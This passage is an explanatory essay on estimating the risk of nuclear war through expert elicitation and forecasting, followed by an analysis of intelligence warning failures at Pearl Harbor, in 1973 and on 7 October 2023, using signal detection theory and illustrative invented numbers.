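Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, by ruling out much higher and lower figures. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of surviving the 66 years of deterrence he counts from 1955 would have been only about one in 1,000. At 0.1 per cent a year, the expected wait for such a war would be roughly 1,000 years, long enough for about 15 crises like the one over Cuba. Hellman thinks at least one of them would probably lead to war.

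The upper bound is sound if the risk has been fairly constant, but the lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, his odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of nuclear war at one in 100, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.015 per cent and an 86 per cent chance that the world would get through all 15 crises.

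Hellman points out that people at the time did not know some of the dangers. The Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which most of Kennedy's advisers had favoured at first. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it does not show what the right figure would be. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the submarine would have fired its torpedo, noting that one of the two officers involved wanted to, but an argument between two people is very little data for a probability.

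If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a year, a child born today would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years. Scouras warns against such long projections because they assume that the risk never declines. He notes that over the past three decades, the perceived main nuclear danger has shifted from Russia to terrorists and back to hostile states.

### Asking experts

Every method eventually requires analysts to ask someone for a judgement, and expert elicitation is a structured way to do so. Organisers define each question precisely, ask specialists for probabilities and reasons, record how unsure they are, and combine the answers. Scouras recommends splitting the problem up so that a specialist on warning systems does not also have to judge Chinese politics. He cautions that elicitation can draw only on what experts know or can work out.

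*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study that Congress requested, reached three overall conclusions. First, there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, so analysts often have only expert judgement. Second, there are many possible scenarios, which depend on one another and on people's perceptions and intentions. Third, different methods suit different purposes, and risk analysis can be useful for narrower questions, such as how reliable a stockpile is, even when the total risk is very uncertain.

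The second part of the study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found few attempts within the American government to assess the overall risk. Officials often relied on leaders' judgement of intelligence reports, or planned for the worst or most likely case. But American intelligence agencies do not analyse how an adversary's actions would interact with American plans, so their reports leave out the American side of any escalation.

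Leaders act on such estimates. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The warning apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to deter him. Russia withdrew from the city that November before its troops were encircled, so nobody can check the estimate.

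### Twenty orders of magnitude

Forecasting tournaments score people on many questions and identify the most accurate, known as superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median specialist gave 8 per cent. These medians do not show how much individuals can disagree.

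The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three workshops in which 36 forecasters and specialists assessed imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would then pass each of five thresholds: 100 more deaths, an adversary's nuclear alert, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

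For one crisis with China, the estimated probabilities of an attack on an American state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If that crisis began once a second, the expected wait for an attack would be about 11 seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest.

Part of this gap comes from multiplication, which can turn moderate disagreements about each step into an enormous disagreement about the result. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance gets an overall probability of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1 per cent chance gets one in 10 billion.

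The participants were also more confident than their discussions suggested. The model included 16 routes to an attack on an American state, and participants on average gave about a 70 to 75 per cent chance that such an attack would come by the route they thought most likely. But they disagreed about which route that was, choosing between five and eight different ones for each crisis.

Carnegie argues that this disagreement reflects how poorly anyone understands escalation and was not created by the forecasting. That is probably true of much of the disagreement, but some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and nobody saw the others' estimates before submitting their own, so discussion might have removed some mistakes. The exercise was more useful for finding neglected steps in escalation. Participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert,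 there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it would do so before 100 more people had died. This makes preventing early alerts promising, even for people who disagree about the total risk.

### The 1.3 per cent estimate for the United States and China

*U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030 at 1.3 per cent. Twenty specialists and forecasters gave anonymous estimates in two workshops, and the organisers combined them using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of unusually high estimates. When estimates differ by orders of magnitude, the choice of average can affect the result as much as the evidence does. For example, the geometric mean of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent is 1 per cent, whereas the ordinary average is about 5 per cent.

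The group then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities. Participants judged that the most important danger was the United States deploying nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific region. With such a deployment, the chance of a nuclear exchange was 3.4 per cent, and without one it was 1.1 per cent. If China took control of Taiwan by force, the chance of a deployment rose to 38 per cent, so the chance of an exchange became

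0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% = 2.0%

A successful invasion of Taiwan would raise the risk surprisingly little because, in this network, a crisis can affect the chance of nuclear war only through an American deployment. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other routes, including cyberattacks and failures of early warning, and say that their figures are not standalone estimates of the risk. They were reassured that a 2024 study with about 150 participants had produced a baseline of 1 per cent. But two groups that use similar information and base rates may agree even if both are wrong.

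### What short-term accuracy shows

Some of the forecasters in these studies had excellent records on questions that resolved within months. Such a record is evidence that they gather information carefully, use base rates and are not swayed by vivid stories. It is much less useful for judging whether their estimate of 1 per cent should have been 0.01 per cent.

The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, hardly penalises this kind of error. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a war does not happen, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01 per cent scores almost exactly zero. If it does happen, the scores are 0.98 and 0.9998. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 questions to show that a forecaster's 1 per cent estimates were too high, even if none of the events occurred.

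In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. Carnegie reports that their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion, so at least some of them were wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

Forecasters can get more useful feedback on the early steps towards a war, which happen more often. Hu and colleagues list eight possible triggers before 2030, with probabilities from 3.9 per cent for a deadly war between China and India to 15 per cent for China seizing an outpost in the South China Sea. If the estimates are right and the triggers are independent, there is still a 48 per cent chance that none of them will happen. Even if several did, they would test only the forecasts of how a crisis begins, not whether it would end in nuclear war.

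## Telling warnings from noise before a surprise attack

Governments rely on intelligence agencies to notice when an enemy is preparing to attack, because an estimate of the risk of war over several years does not help a commander decide whether to put troops on alert tonight. Agencies have often missed these preparations, even when they held evidence that seems obvious in hindsight.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

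On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing 2,403 Americans. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the attack still came as a surprise.

She called evidence of what the enemy was really going to do a signal, and evidence pointing elsewhere noise. The signals had reached the American government, but they were mixed with a great deal of noise. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* lists several of her reasons why nobody picked them out. Officials in Washington were also following the war in Europe, and they paid most attention to evidence that fitted what they already expected. They had been through three alerts since June. Only a few people saw the decoded messages, and only briefly, and each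 assumed that the others had read them the same way. After the attack it was easy to tell which messages had mattered.

A review in The New York Review of Books argues, against Wohlstetter, that the Americans had collected too little intelligence. Between August and the attack they decoded 20 Japanese messages about ship movements at Pearl Harbor, but also 23 about the Panama Canal and 59 about the Philippines. None mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese officials carried messages about the plan by hand, and the fleet kept radio silence. The reviewer thinks that only spies in Tokyo, regular flights over the Japanese fleet or much more work on naval codes could have revealed the target.

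The counts support the reviewer on this point. Anyone relying on them would have expected an attack on the Philippines, which Japan did attack within hours of Pearl Harbor. But commanders in Hawaii could have prepared without knowing the target. On 27 November Washington warned General Walter Short, the army commander there, that Japan might attack at any moment. He replied that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody told him to do more. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected the planes approaching, but a lieutenant told them not to worry. Better intelligence collection might have given the Americans days of warning, but they misread the evidence they had in the last hour.

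### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed partly from work on radar, describes the choice the lieutenant faced. An alarm is a hit if an attack is coming and a false alarm if not. The threshold is how threatening the evidence must look before someone raises an alarm. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, an agency needs better evidence.

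Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency scores the evidence every week, and that an attack follows 1 week in 1,000. At one threshold, the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and 5 per cent of the others. Over 100,000 weeks there are 100 attacks, and the alarm sounds before 90 of them. It also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 quiet weeks. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

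90/(90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The indicator is still informative, since an alarm raises the chance of an attack 18-fold. Most alarms are false because quiet weeks are so much more common.

Whether to act depends on the costs. If a week on alert costs $10 million and would prevent $5 billion of damage in an attack, the alert is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 0.2 per cent. At 1.8 per cent, its expected benefit is nearly nine times its cost, even though more than 98 per cent of such alerts will be unnecessary.

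The table shows what happens at other thresholds, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width in quiet weeks and in weeks before an attack:

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm | Net benefit per 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 27% | 0.4% | $2.2 billion |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 1.8% | $4.0 billion |
| High | 73% | 1% | 6.8% | $3.5 billion |
| Very high | 43% | 0.1% | 30% | $2.2 billion |

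Most alarms are false even at the very high threshold, which misses more than half of all attacks. Staying on alert every week would lose $5 billion per 1,000 weeks, so the medium threshold is well worth using.

A minor precaution, such as an alert, should have a lower threshold than a drastic response. A 2 per cent chance of attack may justify waking the troops, but it is far too low to justify striking first. Real agencies don't know their hit rates because they have seen too few attacks to measure them.

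Several indicators together can be much stronger evidence than one. If two independent indicators of this quality both appear, the chance of an attack rises to 24 per cent, and with three it rises to 85 per cent. But a military exercise can produce troop movements, radio traffic and full ammunition dumps together. If one innocent explanation covers all the signs, they are little better evidence of an attack than a single sign would be.

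### The 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies gather near the front lines and had learned that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families home. An Egyptian source gave a clear warning only the night before.

Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had continued to rate war as unlikely. His analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to hit air bases deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the conception". Egypt was holding an exercise near the Suez Canal, which seemed to explain its troop movements.

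The assumption was reasonable if Egypt wanted to defeat Israel. But President Anwar Sadat wanted only to seize a strip of land across the canal and force negotiations. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed military intelligence for holding on to the conception and recommended removing Zeira and the chief of staff, David Elazar.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas led an attack from Gaza on southern Israel. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

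This time Israel had the enemy's plan, which the army code-named "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence found an early version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a 40-page document that closely matched the eventual attack. It called for attacking on a Jewish holiday or the sabbath and using drones to disable the border cameras.

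Junior staff also saw Hamas rehearsing. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that elite Hamas units were training twice a week to seize Israeli villages. A lieutenant colonel responded to such warnings by saying the idea sounded "imaginary". Sentries reported men studying the border fence. An informant told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, but managers assumed they would hear more if it were true.

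In 2023, Israeli officers assumed that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and did not want a war, so they took the plan as a guide for building up forces and the drills as training. They also doubted that Hamas could carry out the plan. DW reports that Israeli planners expected a raid to cross the border at no more than eight points, but Hamas crossed at more than 60.

On the night before the attack, Shin Bet noticed Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards, which would work better inside Israel. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents discounted the 45 cards because about as many had been activated at the same time a year earlier. That precedent made the cards weak evidence on their own, but agents should still have considered them alongside the plan and the drills. At 3:03 a.m. the agency warned other security bodies of possible "Hamas offensive activity". It also sent a team south, but the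 team was far too small for the attack that followed.

Commanders did not tell the troops on the border about the warning signs. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* attributes this to fear that Hamas would notice the reaction and realise how Israel was watching it. An alert can therefore reveal surveillance methods as well as deprive troops of sleep. The army's inquiry found that there were also reassuring signs that night. Still, JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7* cites an official who said nobody at any level had made a structured assessment of the evidence.

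Official inquiries differ on whether Israel lacked intelligence. According to Ynet, an army inquiry found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance. A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and concluded in November 2025 that a lack of intelligence had not caused the surprise, Israel National News reported. The answer depends largely on what counts as a sign. Israel first saw the attack plan in 2018, but it did not know the date and could not tell from the plan which week was dangerous.

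The assumption also affected what Israel collected, so unlike at Pearl Harbor, poor collection was partly a result of poor interpretation. Hanauer and Connell report that Unit 8200 stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort. It also stopped covering Gaza at night and at weekends, and the attack came early on a Saturday.

Hanauer and Connell mainly blame leaders who ignored good analysis. That fits the evidence about Hamas, but the evidence comes from people searching the files for warnings that came true. To judge the officers fairly, we would need to know how many equally confident warnings they received about Hezbollah, Iran and the West Bank. Ynet reports that only two or three junior analysts insisted that Hamas could carry out its attack plan. The strongest criticism is that the warnings didn't reach the top of the military. Herzi Halevi,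 who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned of the plan only after the war began.

Political leaders have faced less scrutiny than the army. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, because politicians could not agree on who should appoint its members.

### False alarms and warnings that work

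An officer using the invented indicator at its medium threshold for five years would see about 13 false alarms and have a 77 per cent chance of never seeing an attack, so it would be natural for the officer to start ignoring its alarms.

Something like this happened to Elazar in 1973. In May, Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely than they did in October. No attack came that May, and Elazar lost credibility with his colleagues, as the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) notes in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. When Elazar challenged the intelligence officers in October, he could no longer persuade people.

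Evidence from natural hazards suggests that fatigue from false alarms is avoidable. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) finds that people usually keep responding to warnings if they understand why an earlier one was false. But it reports that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it prompt less action over time. Military staff may be harder to reassure than the public, because secrecy often prevents anyone from explaining why an alarm was false.

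Some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings. If an enemy sees defenders preparing and calls off the attack, the warning looks like a mistake even though it succeeded. Suppose that in the invented example, every alert that preceded a planned attack deterred it. The record would then show 5,085 alarms, none followed by an attack, and ten attacks that came without warning. Anyone judging the indicator by that record would scrap it, although it had prevented 90 attacks. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that successes attract little notice even inside governments, because officials can rarely prove that a warning averted a disaster.

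Israel may have mistaken a cancelled attack for a false alarm before 7 October 2023. According to some reports, Hamas meant to attack at Passover that year but cancelled after noticing changes in Israeli deployments, and the army then recorded a false alarm. Other evidence points against this account. Ynet reports that Israeli intelligence did not realise at the time how close Hamas had come to attacking in the spring of 2022 and 2023, and the army's inquiry found that Hamas had delayed the attack to improve the readiness of its elite force.

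### Whether intelligence failures are inevitable

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time and strong beliefs, and reforms decay as memory of the last disaster fades. Most reforms also create new problems. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders stop believing them, and if more agencies give their views, leaders can pick the view they like. He placed most of the blame on leaders who hear correct warnings and dismiss them.

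He also repeated a story about a British official who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and said, "I was only wrong twice." An analyst who never gives a warning can still be right in nearly every year.

Cases from before and after 1978 support Betts's view of leaders. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Douglas Borer and two colleagues, who found that American intelligence gave clear warnings before the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents were pursuing other policies and did not absorb the warnings.

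Critics reply that leaders often ignore warnings because the warnings are too vague to use. The political scientist Erik Dahl argued in 2013 that general warnings are common before attacks, but leaders act on precise ones about who will attack, where and when. If he is right, better intelligence collection can prevent failures, as Wohlstetter's critic also thought. Pearl Harbor fits this argument better than the 7 October attack, because Israeli officers already had a detailed plan for that attack and did not believe it.

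Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead judges separately the quality of the analysis, how well it reached the right people, and how leaders responded. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence predicted the invasion accurately and the government told its allies, but several doubted it. Before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, some junior analysts understood the threat, and the worst failures were in passing on their warnings and acting on them.

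Reform could be worthwhile even if Betts is right that failures are inevitable. If an agency catches 90 per cent of attacks, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 65 per cent. Raising the rate to 95 per cent still leaves a 40 per cent chance of at least one miss, but it halves the expected number of misses. Betts himself favoured small improvements, according to a review of one of his later books (FAS, 2007).

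### Devil's advocates, agreed indicators and plans that tolerate surprise

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit to argue against the prevailing view. Israel's Channel 12 reported that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. The warnings changed little. Someone whose job is to disagree will also disagree in quiet years, so colleagues learn to discount their objections. Weeks before the attack, Southern Command set up separate red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, but they largely endorsed those assumptions. A challenge is more useful when the challenger names evidence that would settle the dispute and someone then looks for it.

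Agencies can also agree on indicators in advance. Analysts list what an enemy would have to do before attacking, and commanders decide how they will respond to each combination of those steps. This makes it harder to explain away each sign as it appears. Israel could have drawn up such a list from the Jericho Wall plan. Turgeman's review found that Hamas had improved its ability to hit observation posts with drones and to breach the barrier in the year before the war, and the plan required both.

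An enemy can get around a list of warning signs by repeating its preparations until they seem normal, as Egypt did with its exercises. Commanders make this easier if they raise the threshold for responding after each false alarm. They could instead keep the same threshold and use a smaller response, such as checking the cameras and manning existing border posts.

Wohlstetter doubted that better intelligence would ever provide certainty, and concluded, "Our plans must work without it." In 1973 Israel's defence relied on reservists, and its plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice to call them up. In 2023 it relied on a fence with sensors and remote-controlled guns. Hamas quickly disabled these, and only a few companies of soldiers stood behind the fence. Like the sea wall at Fukushima, both plans were liable to fail abruptly once events went beyond what they assumed.

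Permanent forces large enough to stop any attack would cost too much, as staying on alert every week did in the invented example. Some protections are much cheaper, such as backup communications or a reserve force close enough to arrive within an hour. They also make false alarms less dangerous, just as missiles that can survive a first strike give leaders time to check a warning.
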